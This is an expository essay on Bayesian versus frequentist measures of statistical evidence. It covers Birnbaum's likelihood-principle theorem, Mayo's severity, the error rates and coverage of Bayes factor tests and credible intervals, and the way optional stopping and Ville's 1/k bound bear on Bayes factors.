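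The same argument applies to any two results with proportional likelihoods. A frequentist who accepts both premises must therefore give up p-values as measures of evidence.

### Is the proof sound?

Mayo argues that a researcher can accept both principles and reject the likelihood principle without contradiction. In Mayo's version of conditionality, which follows Cox, a researcher must use the sampling distribution of the experiment that produced the data and not average over the other one. Within the mixture, both coin results have a p-value of 0.053, the average of 0.073 and 0.033, so step 3 is correct about calculations that average. But a researcher who knows which plan produced the data has to report 0.073 or 0.033. Under this version, the equalities in steps 2 and 3 refer to different calculations, so they cannot be combined.

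Several statisticians replied that this is not the theorem Birnbaum proved. Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, says that Birnbaum's conditionality principle requires only that the same data lead to the same inference in the mixture and in the component experiment, without specifying which calculation to use. Dawid agrees that the likelihood principle does not follow from sufficiency and Cox's instruction, but says that this has nothing to do with Birnbaum's theorem. Bjørnstad (2014), in another discussion of the paper, argues that its main contention rests on a misunderstanding of the proof.

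Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, locate the disagreement more exactly by separating the output of a method from the inference that a person draws. Mayo applies sufficiency to the output and conditionality to the inference, which blocks the proof. The proof works when both principles apply to the inference or both apply to the output. In the coin example, a researcher who reports 0.073 or 0.033, depending on which plan the flip selected, satisfies conditionality but violates Birnbaum's sufficiency principle, because the reports differ for two results with the same sufficient summary. A researcher who reports 0.053 for both results satisfies sufficiency but violates conditionality.

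Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, makes a different criticism, that the proof also needs to assume that if results A and B provide equal evidence, and B and C do too, then A and C do. With that assumption, the likelihood principle follows from a stronger conditionality principle without the sufficiency principle. The stronger principle lets a researcher condition on any ancillary statistic, which is one whose distribution does not depend on θ.

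An experiment can have more than one ancillary, and the choice can matter a great deal to a frequentist. Peña and Berger analyse an example of Evans's in which θ is either 1 or 2 and there are two ancillaries. If θ is 1, the maximum likelihood estimate is right half the time given one ancillary and a third of the time given the other. The likelihood ratio is 2 either way. Peña and Berger agree that this is a problem for frequentists, and know of no rule that always picks the right ancillary. But they reply that chaining equalities only means applying the accepted principles more than once, and that Birnbaum's proof requires only fifty-fifty mixtures.

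The theorem is correct. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, restate it for models with finitely many outcomes and parameter values and verify their results in Lean, a program that checks proofs. A chain of four conditioning steps connects any two results with proportional likelihoods. The paper leaves open whether the conditionality principle should treat the evidence before and after conditioning as equal. Some frequentists would say that conditioning improves the evidence, as it seems to in the example of the two instruments, in which case the two would not be equal. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) reports that critics have found no specific flaw in the proof, and describes a revised conditionality principle that does not lead to the likelihood principle.

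Mayo's paper is therefore better as a case for rejecting one of Birnbaum's premises than as a refutation of his proof. Birnbaum himself came to reject one. He complained that likelihood gave no way to control the probability of misleading interpretations, and in 1975 he blamed his unqualified equivalence version of conditionality for "the monster of the likelihood axiom". Dawid thinks restricting the premises is logically sound but "reeks of adhockery". So the theorem supports Jeffreys only for people who accept both premises as Birnbaum stated them.

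### How often would chance produce so large a discrepancy?

Mayo (2014), in *Sir Harold Jeffreys' (tail area) one-liner*, replies to the objection that counting the more extreme results makes H0 harder to reject, because their probability is added to that of the observed result and the total must be small. Exactly 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses is very improbable, but the tail area is about one half, so no test would reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Mayo also argues that we need to choose a measure of discrepancy before we can say what H0 predicts. The tail area is then the probability, under H0, of a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one. If that probability is high, the discrepancy is poor evidence against H0.

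A reader named Laurie makes the point more simply in a comment on the post. A hypothesis can predict, with 95% probability, that a standard normal variable will fall between −1.96 and 1.96. If the value is 2.3, the researcher rejects the hypothesis because the observed value is one it predicted would not occur.

This deals with a crude version of Jeffreys's objection, in which a test rejects H0 merely because more extreme results were possible. But Jeffreys had already rejected the probability of the observed result as a standard, so showing that the tail area is stricter than that probability doesn't help much. The tail area is often more lenient than his own standard, the ratio of the observed result's probabilities under two hypotheses, as Berger and Sellke showed with their bounds.

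In the same comments, Richard Morey gives an example that shows what remains of the objection. Two null hypotheses both give the observed result a probability of 0.049. The first gives no probability to anything larger, and the second gives larger results a probability of 0.02. The p-values are therefore 0.049 and 0.069, so a test at the 5% level rejects the first hypothesis and retains the second. Both predicted the observed result equally well, and the test retains the second only because it also gave some probability to results that did not occur. Morey offered the example to explain Jeffreys's sentence, not to defend it, but the only defence of using tail areas here is that the two tests would otherwise have different error rates.

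### What else could the experiment have shown?

That answer leads to the main frequentist position, that a result is informative only relative to the other results the experiment could have produced. In a comment on a post by Stephen Senn, Mayo uses the example of the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a wall and then paints a bull's-eye around each bullet hole. The bull's-eyes are no evidence of good aim, because this procedure would have produced them however bad the aim was. Mayo's idea of severity generalises this point by holding that data support a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were.

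A Bayesian can agree about the sharpshooter without considering unobserved results. Good and bad shooters are equally certain to get bull's-eyes under this procedure, so the Bayes factor is 1. The procedure matters here because it changes the likelihood. The disagreement is over features of a procedure that change the likelihood only by a constant factor, such as the stopping plan in the coin example. Repeated looks at accumulating data are the best-known case.

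Frequentists are right that 3.3% of people who toss a fair coin until the third tail will see nine or more heads, and a journal editor who receives many such reports has reason to care. But Jeffreys asked how strongly these particular tosses support one hypothesis against another. Frequentists replace that question with one about the reliability of a procedure. Their argument answers Jeffreys only if every acceptable measure of evidence must come with a guarantee of reliability, which is what he and the frequentists disagree about.

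The frequentist position also has awkward consequences. Suppose, in an example adapted from John Pratt, that a scale can't register anything above 100 kg, and every reading in a study falls between 60 and 90 kg. The limit affected none of these readings, but it changed the probabilities of readings that never occurred. A strict frequentist therefore has to recalculate the p-value on learning about the limit, and again on learning that the researcher had a larger scale ready for heavier subjects.

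### Is the prior to blame?

Senn (2015), in *Double Jeopardy?*, traces the conflict to Jeffreys's prior rather than the tail area. Jeffreys wanted data to be able to make a scientific law probable. Under Laplace's older method, which spreads the prior evenly, someone who had seen one in a thousand of England's feathered animals, all with beaks, would give a probability of only about 1/1000 to the law that every feathered animal in England has a beak. Jeffreys fixed this by putting a lump of prior probability on the law. Posterior probabilities under Laplace's kind of prior are close to p-values, so Senn regards this as a dispute between two kinds of Bayesian that would continue even if everyone gave up p-values.

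He adds that a Bayesian who uses Jeffreys's prior should not also require the posterior probability of H0 to fall to 0.05 before giving it up. The lump of prior probability on H0 already expresses the preference for a simple law, and demanding strong evidence as well would apply that preference twice. The researcher should choose the more probable hypothesis. Nine heads in 12 tosses would then be enough to prefer a biased coin, at odds of 1.43 to 1.

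Senn is right about the size of the gap, and his argument is a good reason not to judge a p-value by how closely it matches a posterior probability. But without the lump, an even prior over θ gives a posterior probability of 0.046 that the coin favours tails under both stopping plans, while the p-values are still 0.073 and 0.033. Changing the prior can bring the Bayesian number close to the p-value, but it doesn't explain why a p-value should depend on sequences that nobody saw.

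### Predictive irrelevance

Wagenmakers, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *The Principle of Predictive Irrelevance*, turn Jeffreys's complaint into a positive rule. If two models predicted the data equally well, the data give no reason to prefer either. In their example, two meteorologists forecast the weather for three days. For the second day, both give partly cloudy skies a 40% chance, but they disagree about the chances of rain, overcast skies and sunshine. The day turns out partly cloudy. This gives no information about which of them is the better forecaster, and their disagreement about the weather that did not occur is irrelevant.

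They then apply the rule to a coin that is either fair or has the same face on both sides, in which case two heads and two tails are equally likely. One toss lands tails. That result has probability one half under both hypotheses, so it doesn't favor either. It does show that the coin, if unfair, has two tails, and a researcher who looked only at this might mistakenly count the toss as evidence against a fair coin.

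The same mistake can happen with any amount of data. Wagenmakers and colleagues construct a sequence of 1,000 tosses by choosing each outcome to keep the Bayes factor as close to 1 as possible. They prove that as any such sequence grows, the 95% confidence interval eventually excludes one half and the p-value tends to zero. The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox is the same effect in the normal example, where a Bayes factor of 1 corresponds to a p-value of 0.031 for 100 measurements and 0.0024 for 10,000.

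With a different prior under H1, the same sequence would favour one of the hypotheses, so data are irrelevant only to a comparison between two fully specified forecasters. The rule also differs from the likelihood principle. Normalised maximum likelihood, one of the two methods that Wagenmakers and colleagues use to support the rule, divides by a sum over every data set that could have occurred.

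We can't use the principle to judge whether either forecaster is any good. On the third day, both gave rain a 5% chance, and it rained. This doesn't change how they compare, but someone relying on their forecasts might begin to doubt them both.

### Testing a law when nobody has an alternative

The case for a reference distribution is strongest when researchers suspect that a model is wrong but have no alternative to it. This happens often, and they cannot compute a Bayes factor without a second hypothesis. To judge whether a discrepancy between the model and the data is surprising, they have to know how large such discrepancies would usually be if the model were true, and that depends on data sets that did not occur.

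Jeffreys doubted that rejecting a law without an alternative was of any use. His example in *Theory of Probability* is the history of gravitation. Newton's law did not fit all the data available in Newton's lifetime, and a century passed before Laplace explained a large irregularity in the motions of Jupiter and Saturn. Jeffreys says that at every date a modern significance test would have rejected every known law and left astronomers with none. Yet Newton's law kept improving predictions, and scientists had reason to drop it only when Einstein's theory offered something better.

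This is a good argument against discarding a law, but not against looking for faults in it. Jeffreys allowed that researchers could point to discrepancies that might need more attention, and he did so in the same book when he tested whether earthquakes are independent events that follow the same monthly pattern every year. Using 8,047 epicentres recorded from 1918 to 1933, he found a χ² of 707 against an expected value of 165, and declared that no significance test was needed. He explained the discrepancy only afterwards, by noting that earthquakes come in groups, such as the aftershocks of the 1923 Tokyo earthquake. He could interpret the 707 only by comparing it with 165, which is an average over data sets that never occurred.

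The likelihood principle does not forbid this kind of check because, as Mayo points out, it applies only within a model that the researcher has already accepted. A third discussion of Mayo's paper (2014) calls it misleading to cite Birnbaum's theorem against model checking. A p-value can therefore give a researcher reason to re-examine a model, even if Jeffreys was right that it should not be used to choose between two hypotheses under consideration.

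## Can a Bayesian test be judged by its error rates and coverage?

A researcher who plans a 5% significance test knows before collecting data how often it will reject a true null hypothesis. The calculation of a Bayes factor doesn't set how often a large value will favor the wrong hypothesis, so a researcher who plans to report one has no such error rate in advance. Frequentists conclude that a Bayesian can report strong evidence from a procedure that often misleads.

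### Severity

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, gives the fullest version of this criticism. For Mayo, data are evidence for a claim only if they agree with it and would have had a high probability of fitting it worse if it were false. Mayo calls this probability the severity.

In Mayo's example, the mean temperature of a body of water should not exceed 150 degrees Fahrenheit. An engineer takes 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 10, so the standard error of the mean is 1. The sample mean is 152. The severity is 0.98 for the claim that the true mean is above 150, 0.84 for above 151, 0.50 for above 152 and 0.16 for above 153. The data are good evidence that the water is too warm but poor evidence that its mean temperature is above 153.

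A large Bayes factor can satisfy the first condition without satisfying the second. According to Mayo, this happens when both hypotheses being compared are false, or when the researcher derived the hypothesis from the data.

### When both hypotheses may be false

Suppose that under H1, 90% of swans are white, and under H0, all swans are black. One white swan makes the Bayes factor in favour of H1 infinite, because that observation has zero probability under H0. H1 could still be badly wrong. If 30% of the swans in a large sample were white, the Bayes factor would still be infinite, though neither hypothesis would be close to the truth.

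The problem also arises with Val Johnson's recommendation to test H0 against a single alternative placed exactly at the cut-off for rejection. At a one-sided α of 0.005, a result on the cut-off gives a Bayes factor of about 28 and, with even prior odds, a posterior probability of 0.97 for that alternative. Mayo points out that the severity for the claim that the effect is larger than the cut-off is only 0.5.

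A Bayesian can reply that 0.97 is the probability that the effect equals the alternative value, given that it equals either that value or zero, and not the probability that the effect is at least that large. This is correct, but researchers who write "strong evidence for H1" rarely state the condition, and readers will take the phrase to mean more than that.

Jeffreys's tests avoid the problem because H1 covers every value except the one in H0. Mayo accepts that these hypotheses are exhaustive within the model. The remaining objection is to averaging over H1's prior, which can give a test little chance of detecting small effects.

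### Hypotheses found in the data

Mayo's other main example is a clinical trial in which a drug shows no benefit. The researcher then searches the patients by age, sex, employment and medical condition, and tries different measures of benefit, until some group on the drug does better than its controls. The Bayes factor for that group is the same whether the researcher named the group in advance or found it by searching. It also doesn't depend on whether the researcher chose to stop collecting data once the results looked good.

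The size of the problem depends on how the researcher sets up H1. Suppose there are 20 separate subgroups with 100 measurements each, and the drug does nothing in any of them. With the normal prior used earlier, whose standard deviation is σ, each subgroup has a 0.9% chance of producing a BF10 above 3, and the chance that at least one does is 16%. If the researcher instead sets the alternative equal to the effect observed in each subgroup, BF10 is exp(z²/2). This exceeds 3 whenever |z| is above 1.48, which happens in 14% of subgroups, and the chance of at least one such result is 95%.

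The usual Bayesian answer is that a benefit confined to one odd subgroup has low prior odds. Mayo thinks this "misidentifies what the problem really is", because the search through subgroups made the test less able to detect an error, whether or not the hypothesis was believable. A plausible subgroup effect can also come from a search that would have turned up something regardless.

Bayesians have a better answer, which is to test the hypothesis behind the search. Let H1 say that the drug works in exactly one of the 20 subgroups, with each equally likely. The Bayes factor for H1 is then the average of the 20 separate Bayes factors. If the best subgroup has a BF10 of 3 and each of the others has 0.16 (the value for z = 1), the average is about 0.3, so the data favour "no effect anywhere" by more than 3 to 1. This calculation penalises the search without using an error rate, but like a frequentist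 correction for multiple tests, it requires the researcher to disclose all 20 results.

Frequentists also disagree about which error rate applies to a search through many subgroups. When there is no real effect, a test of one subgroup at the 5% level wrongly rejects 5% of the time, while a search through 20 finds at least one significant result 64% of the time. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) argues that the 64% is not an inflated version of the 5%, because the two rates belong to tests of different null hypotheses. It compares them to the error rates of two brands of pregnancy test, where one may be higher without being an inflated version of the other. The paper is right that the two rates are defined differently, but a researcher who reports a subgroup because it looked best is reporting the result of a search, so the 64% rate applies to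 that claim.

### How often does a Bayes factor test err?

A rule such as "reject H0 when BF10 is above 3" has error rates that anyone can calculate, and they change with the sample size. The table uses the normal prior with standard deviation σ. Its last three columns assume a true effect of 0.1σ.

| n | z needed for BF10 > 3 | Type I error rate | Power of the BF10 > 3 rule | Power of the 5% test | Chance that BF01 > 3 |
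|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.5% | 3% | 6% | 35% |
| 100 | 2.62 | 0.9% | 5% | 17% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 3.02 | 0.25% | 56% | 89% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 3.38 | 0.07% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

The rule's Type I rate falls as the sample grows, but this leaves it with less power than the significance test. With 1,000 measurements, it detects an effect of 0.1σ in 56% of experiments, compared with 89% for the significance test. The critics' strongest support is in the last column, where the Bayes factor favours "no effect" by more than 3 to 1 in 71% of experiments with 100 measurements and a real effect of 0.1σ.

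If H0 is true, the chance that BF10 will exceed some number k is guaranteed in advance to be at most 1/k. Every data set with a BF10 above k is more than k times as probable under H1 as under H0. Their total probability under H1 is at most 1, so under H0 it is at most 1/k. Mayo considers this bound almost useless because it applies only to two fully specified hypotheses, chosen in advance, one of which must be true.

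That is too strict, because averaging over a prior that the researcher fixed in advance turns H1 into a single probability distribution for the data. The bound therefore holds for a true point null against any such H1. It does not hold for every effect size under H1, since the 71% in the table is far above one third. But the chance of a BF01 above 3, averaged over all the effects in the prior, does stay below one third, and is 12% for 100 measurements. The average is low because only 8% of the prior lies within 0.1σ of zero.

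Whether the 71% matters depends on whether effects of 0.1σ matter. A researcher who cares about them should not use a prior under which effects of around σ are typical. With 100 measurements, narrowing the prior's standard deviation to 0.17σ raises the Type I rate of the BF10 > 3 rule from 0.9% to 2.9%, and widening it to 10σ lowers the rate to 0.07%. *The Bayes factor reversal paradox* (Lovric, 2025) proves that in this model any result significant at the 5% level can favour either hypothesis, depending on the prior variance. The error rates of a Bayes factor test therefore depend as much on the prior as on the rest of the test.

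The falling Type I error rate of a Bayes factor test is also an advantage, because both kinds of error become rarer as data accumulate. A 5% test still rejects 5% of true nulls after 10,000 measurements, although a stricter threshold would reject almost none of them and still detect nearly every effect of 0.1σ.

### Coverage on average and at each value

A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the parameter's posterior probability, and a researcher can use it as a test by rejecting any value outside it. If the interval misses the true value too often, this test rejects true hypotheses too often.

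If one observation, x, comes from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and the prior on θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then the posterior is normal with mean x/2 and variance 1/2. The 95% credible interval is therefore x/2 ± 1.39, while the usual 95% confidence interval is x ± 1.96.

| True θ | Coverage of the credible interval | Coverage of the confidence interval |
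|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 95% |
| 1 | 96% | 95% |
| 2 | 78% | 95% |
| 3 | 41% | 95% |
| 4 | 11% | 95% |

The prior pulls the centre of the interval halfway towards zero. If θ is 3, a typical observation x is near 3 and the interval is centred near 1.5, so it reaches 3 only when x is above 3.23.

Yet the credible interval's coverage, averaged over its prior, is exactly 95%. For any x, the interval contains 95% of the θ values that could have produced it, weighted by the prior. If θ is really drawn from the prior, it lies more than 3 from zero in only 0.27% of problems, and the near-certain coverage around zero makes up for the low coverage there. The credible interval is also 29% shorter than the confidence interval. Frequentists object that a scientist has only one θ, which may be 3.

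### Fraser's and Wasserman's examples

Fraser (2011), in *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?*, asks how often Bayesian statements are true when the prior is a mathematical convention. If the data are the parameter θ plus random error, a flat prior gives a posterior that agrees exactly with confidence statements. Lindley proved in 1958 that the agreement holds only for models that can be rewritten in this form. He took this as an argument against confidence, while Fraser takes it as an argument against the Bayesian calculation.

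In particle physics, a new particle would raise the rate a detector records above a known background. A simplified model has one normal observation with standard deviation 1 and a mean θ that cannot be below zero, with a flat prior on the allowed values. The posterior lies entirely above zero, so its median does too. The posterior probability that θ exceeds this median is 50%. But if there is no particle and θ is zero, θ never exceeds the median. It does so in about 38% of experiments when θ is 1 and 49% when θ is 2.

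When θ is zero, the complementary statement, that θ lies below the median, is always true, so the intervals fail in only one direction. The prior also gave no probability to θ being exactly zero. A physicist who thinks there may be no particle should give that value positive probability, as Jeffreys did. Still, the example shows that a prior that looks neutral can lead a Bayesian to report a signal, with stated confidence, in every experiment where there is none.

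In Fraser's other main example, a researcher measures both coordinates of an unknown point in the plane, each with a standard error of 1, to estimate its distance from the origin. Measurement error adds 2, on average, to the squared distance. A flat prior over the plane adds 2 more, so the posterior mean of the squared distance is too high by 4 on average. The true distance therefore exceeds the posterior median less than half the time, whatever that distance is.

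Averaging over the prior solved the problem in the table above, but it cannot do so here. A flat prior over an infinite plane is not a probability distribution, so no sequence of real problems could follow it. Fraser argues more generally that Bayes' theorem needs two probability distributions to produce a third, and that the result carries no guarantee if a researcher invents one of them.

*Frasian Inference* (Wasserman, 2011) argues that the coverage problems of Bayesian methods get much worse when there are many unknowns. With 100 observations, a band reaching 0.136 above and below the observed cumulative distribution curve has at least a 95% chance of containing the whole true curve, whatever the true distribution. The usual Bayesian band has a worst-case coverage of zero. In a missing-data problem due to Robins and Ritov, the frequentist interval halves in width when the sample size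 quadruples. A Bayesian interval with correct coverage shrinks at best logarithmically, so halving its width requires at least squaring the sample size.

Bayesians have replied that they never promised coverage at each parameter value. One discussion of Fraser's paper (2012) notes that Bayesian inference need not meet frequentist criteria, though researchers in some applications have treated credible intervals as confidence intervals. Another (2011) explains that the Bayesian calculation assumes the true value came from a specific, known prior. This describes the calculation fairly, but it gives no assurance of coverage to anyone who reads a Bayesian interval without believing its prior.

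In simple cases, more data usually bring coverage closer to 95%. Berger cites a theorem by John Hartigan about 95% credible intervals that leave 2.5% of the posterior at each end. For almost any prior that rules out no values, their coverage differs from 95% by an amount that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of observations. In the example with θ = 3, coverage rises from 41% with one observation to 86% with ten and 94% with 100. The theorem does not help with Wasserman's problems, where the number of unknowns is very large or infinite.

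### A correct average can hide what the data show

Coverage can be a poor summary of what a researcher knows. Berger gives an example from a book written with Robert Wolpert. Each of two observations equals θ + 1 or θ − 1, with equal probability. The researcher reports the value of θ as the average of the observations if they differ, and as their common value minus 1 if they agree.

This procedure gives the right θ in 75% of experiments. But if the two observations differ, they must be θ + 1 and θ − 1, so their average is certainly θ. If they agree, the procedure is right only half the time. Nobody who understands the experiment would report 75% confidence after seeing the data. A Bayesian with a flat prior reports 100% if the observations differ and 50% if they agree.

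The 100% and 50% also average to 75%, so a frequentist can report them and the long-run guarantee still holds. Berger scores a report by its squared difference from 1 if the answer is right and from 0 if it is wrong. The average squared difference is 3/16 for the constant report and 2/16 for the one that depends on the data, so the second is more accurate. The example therefore counts against reporting the same coverage whatever the data, but not against frequentism, since frequentists can calculate error rates conditional on the kind of data observed.

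### Which errors should a test control?

Readers of a journal may care less about α than about the share of reported effects that are false. Berger's simulation runs many tests of θ = 0 on normal data and records how often H0 was true among tests whose p-value fell in a given range. If half of all the nulls tested are true, H0 is true in at least 22% of the tests with p near 0.05, and typically in more than 50%.

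The 22% is a minimum that applies only if every real effect has the size most likely to produce a p-value of 0.05. In epidemiology, an estimated 90% or so of nulls are true before testing. At that share, at least 72% of the nulls are true when p is near 0.05, and typically more than 90%. These figures apply to p-values close to 0.05, not to all p-values below it, many of which are far smaller.

A frequentist can answer that a 5% test does not guarantee anything about this share. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) adds that researchers cannot know how many nulls are true at the start. It also repeats Mayo's objection that calculations of this share confuse a Type I error probability with a posterior probability. Lowering α in a test raises the rate of missed effects, but in these calculations it only lowers the share of false findings, so the trade-off seems to disappear.

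There is still a trade-off, though. With ten measurements, a true effect of 0.5σ and half the nulls true, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 cuts the share of findings that are false from 12% to 6%, but raises the share of real effects that the test misses from 65% to 84%. The objection about the unknown prior is stronger. Berger's figures are an argument against treating p = 0.05 as a 5% chance of being wrong, but not against α as the rate at which a test rejects true nulls.

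Berger's later paper sorts frequentists according to what they average over. Empirical frequentists apply Neyman's principle that reported accuracy should match accuracy in actual use. Procedural frequentists imagine repeating one problem with its parameters fixed, which is the standard Fraser applies. Computational frequentists only require that a method average over possible data in some way, as a p-value does, and Berger finds that requirement unconvincing. Conditional frequentists want both long-run accuracy and a report suited to the observed data, as in the example with two observations.

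Berger regards the empirical standard as the most important. A procedure can satisfy the procedural standard and fail this one. Suppose a drug company tests each drug for pain relief, then blood pressure, then weight loss and so on, each at the 5% level, and stops at the first test that does not reject. The chance that a drug gets any false claim is at most 5%. But if half the null hypotheses are true and the list of possible effects is endless, at least 9.5% of the drugs with any claimed effect have at least one false claim.

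Posterior probabilities meet the empirical standard if the priors match the real frequencies. In that case, H0 is true in 28% of all the tests that report a posterior probability of 0.28 for it. This holds for both large and small samples, and a Bayes factor of 5 means the same thing whether it came from a good experiment or a bad one. Bayesian tests can therefore guarantee the long-run share of reports that are right, but this guarantee depends on the priors, while the frequentist guarantee needs no prior and concerns the share of true hypotheses that are not rejected.

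### A Bayesian version of severity

Some Bayesians accept that a good test must be severe but reject Mayo's measure of severity. In *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) return to the water example and suppose that the normal temperature is 100 degrees instead of 150. A mean of 152 would then be an obvious emergency, but the severity for the claim that the true mean is above 153 is still 0.16. They find it absurd that the normal temperature makes no difference to the severity.

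Mayo replies that it does make a difference to the test of the normal temperature. A reading 50 standard errors above 100 would be overwhelming evidence of a rise, or a reason to suspect the thermometer, but it would not show that the mean exceeds 153. Mayo is right about this, and many Bayesians would agree, because a flat prior gives a posterior probability of only 0.16 that the mean is above 153. Whether to act is a separate question that depends on the consequences of waiting.

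Van Dongen and colleagues call a test severe if its hypotheses make specific and sharply different predictions, so that strong evidence one way or the other is likely. Their example compares two treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder. Under a vague hypothesis, the success rate is below 50% for one treatment and above 50% for the other. Under a specific one, the rates are 20–30% and 70–80%. They compare each hypothesis with a model that allows any pair of rates, and suppose that 25% of patients recover on one treatment and 75% on the other. The specific hypothesis then gets a Bayes factor of 4.37 with four patients per treatment, while the vague one gets only 3.89 with 20 per treatment.

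They also control errors at the planning stage. Before collecting data, the researcher picks a Bayes factor threshold such as 3 and calculates how often the planned experiment would give misleading evidence. For two groups of 36 people and a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations, *A Bayesian perspective on severity* puts the chance of misleading evidence for H0 at 9.6% and the chance of an inconclusive result at 55.1%. With 190 people in each group, the chance of misleading evidence is 1% or less.

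The authors then define evidence for a claim as a Bayes factor above the threshold from a test with a low probability of misleading evidence. Mayo finds this inconsistent, because they also say, following the likelihood principle, that the assessment of the evidence after the experiment is the same whether or not the test was severe. A low probability of misleading evidence therefore cannot also be a condition for having evidence. The planned error rate also assumes that the claim's competitor is true, while severity concerns what would happen if the claim were false in any way.

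The inconsistency is real, but it lies in the definition rather than the method. A Bayesian can use error rates to decide which experiment to run, then judge the evidence by the Bayes factor alone. This gives up the idea Mayo cares about most, that severity is part of the evidence. Mayo would have Bayesians report the severity of their claims alongside the Bayes factor. Anyone who doubts the prior has reason to want the severity, since it does not depend on a prior.

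### What happens when the prior is wrong?

Some Bayesians answer this whole critique with a different guarantee. Metzger argues in *What Do Bayesians Guarantee?* that people whose beliefs obey the laws of probability can never be led into a set of bets that is certain to lose, while people who break those laws can. But consistent beliefs can still give poor coverage. A Bayesian who uses the normal prior above when θ is 5 is consistent, yet the 95% interval contains θ only about 1% of the time.

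The loss of coverage depends on how the prior is wrong. Suppose the analyst's prior for θ has a standard deviation of 1, but the true values in a long run of problems have a standard deviation of 2. The 95% intervals from one observation then contain the truth 78% of the time, or 62% if the true standard deviation is 3. Berger's imaginary program reported 90% confidence while its intervals contained the truth 70% of the time because people who turn their opinions into priors tend to make them too narrow.

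Choosing too wide a prior as a precaution does little harm to intervals, but it can make a test of a point null overstate the probability that the null is true. If the analyst's prior standard deviation is 3 and the true standard deviation of the effects is 1, coverage is 96% and the intervals are about a third longer than necessary. For the test, suppose half the nulls are true and the real effects have a standard deviation of 0.2σ, but the analyst sets it at σ. With 100 measurements and z = 1.96, the analyst reports a posterior probability of 0.60 for H0, but H0 is true in only 32% of such results.

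A wrong prior probability for H0 can do even more harm. If a Bayesian assumes even odds and finds a BF10 of 3, the posterior probability of H0 is 0.25. If 90% of nulls in the field are true, the correct figure is 0.75. In Berger (2023), *Rejoinder of "Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism"*, the share of rejections that are false is more sensitive to the proportion of true nulls than to power. Bayesian reports can be accurate in the long run where that proportion can be estimated, as in genetic studies that run huge numbers of similar tests, but a single study of a new question provides no way to estimate it.

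Wasserman recommends using the prior to shape the method and a frequentist calculation to provide the guarantee. To predict a new observation, for example, the researcher uses the Bayesian predictive density only to rank how unusual each possible value is, and keeps the values that are not too unusual compared with the data already collected. The resulting region has at least its stated coverage even if the prior and the model are both wrong, though a bad prior makes the region longer. In Wasserman's illustration, the prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the true value is 5, and there are two observations. The purely Bayesian 95% region then contains a new observation only about 70% of the time.

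The same approach works for the subgroup search. With 20 subgroups and an overall α of 0.05, the standard correction tests each at 0.0025. A researcher who expected the benefit in one particular group can test that group at 0.025 and the other 19 at 0.0013. The chance of any false rejection is still at most 5%, provided the researcher chooses these levels before seeing the results.

A researcher can treat BF10 as an ordinary test statistic and choose the threshold that gives a Type I error rate of 5%. With 1,000 measurements and the normal prior of standard deviation σ, that threshold is 0.22, so the researcher would reject H0 even when the data favour it by up to 4.6 to 1.

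## Does a Bayes factor survive stopping the experiment when the result looks good?

The error rates so far assume that the researcher fixed the sample size in advance. Many researchers instead look at the results as they come in and then decide whether to collect more data, which is called optional stopping. Sanborn and Hills, in *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, cite a survey in which 58% of researchers admitted to collecting more data after checking whether their results were significant, and 22% admitted to stopping early because they had found the result they were looking for. Researchers can have good reasons to do this, since brain scans, for example, are expensive and a clear answer may come early.

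### Repeated looks at a significance test

In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how optional stopping affects a 5% test. In their setup, a researcher collects equal batches of normal data with known variance, tests a true H0 after each batch, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05.

| Number of looks | Chance of rejecting a true H0 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
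| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| No limit | 100% |

The last row follows from how z changes as data accumulate. Neighbouring looks share most of their data, so the second look adds only three percentage points to the error rate. But the correlation between z now and z after 100 times as many observations is only 0.1, so the later look is almost an independent test, with its own 5% chance of rejecting a true H0. A researcher who keeps collecting data and testing indefinitely will therefore eventually reject H0, even if it is true.

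Frequentists allow researchers to look at the data early, but require them to account for the stopping rule when calculating the error rate, which means using a stricter threshold at each look.

### Why the stopping rule cancels out of the Bayes factor

A Bayes factor needs no such adjustment. Suppose a researcher plans to stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, and does so after 40 observations. Given those observations, the rule was certain to stop the experiment there, whichever hypothesis is true. It therefore multiplies the probability of the data by 1 under both H0 and H1, leaving their ratio unchanged. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* explains intuitively that the rule makes data with p just below the threshold especially common, but does so under both hypotheses.

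Edwards, Lindman and Savage applied the likelihood principle to stopping rules in 1963 and concluded that researchers may collect data "until a point has been proven or disproven", or until they run out of time, money or patience.

The argument establishes that the Bayes factor for a given data set is the same whether or not the researcher stopped because the result looked good. A researcher who wants to reject H0 can still collect data until the Bayes factor is high, just as others do until the p-value is low, and the argument doesn't establish how often this will succeed when H0 is true.

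### The 1/k bound

When H0 is true, the chance that BF10 ever reaches k is at most 1/k, however often the researcher looks at the data and however long the experiment runs. This bound holds if H0 is a point null with no free parameters and H1 has a proper prior (one whose total probability is 1) that the researcher fixed in advance. The proof extends the argument for a fixed sample size.

1. List every possible sequence of data that ends at the moment BF10 first reaches k. An experiment can produce at most one of them, because each ends at the first such moment. Under any single probability distribution, their probabilities therefore add up to at most 1.
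2. By the definition of the Bayes factor, each sequence is at least k times as probable under H1 as under H0.
3. The total probability of the sequences under H0 is therefore at most 1/k of their total under H1, which is at most 1.

For continuous measurements, densities and integrals replace the probabilities and sums. The result is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. It applies to any non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and whose expected next value always equals its present value, like the money of a gambler who plays fair games and cannot borrow. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in k chance of ever holding k times the starting stake. Under H0, BF10 behaves like the gambler's money.

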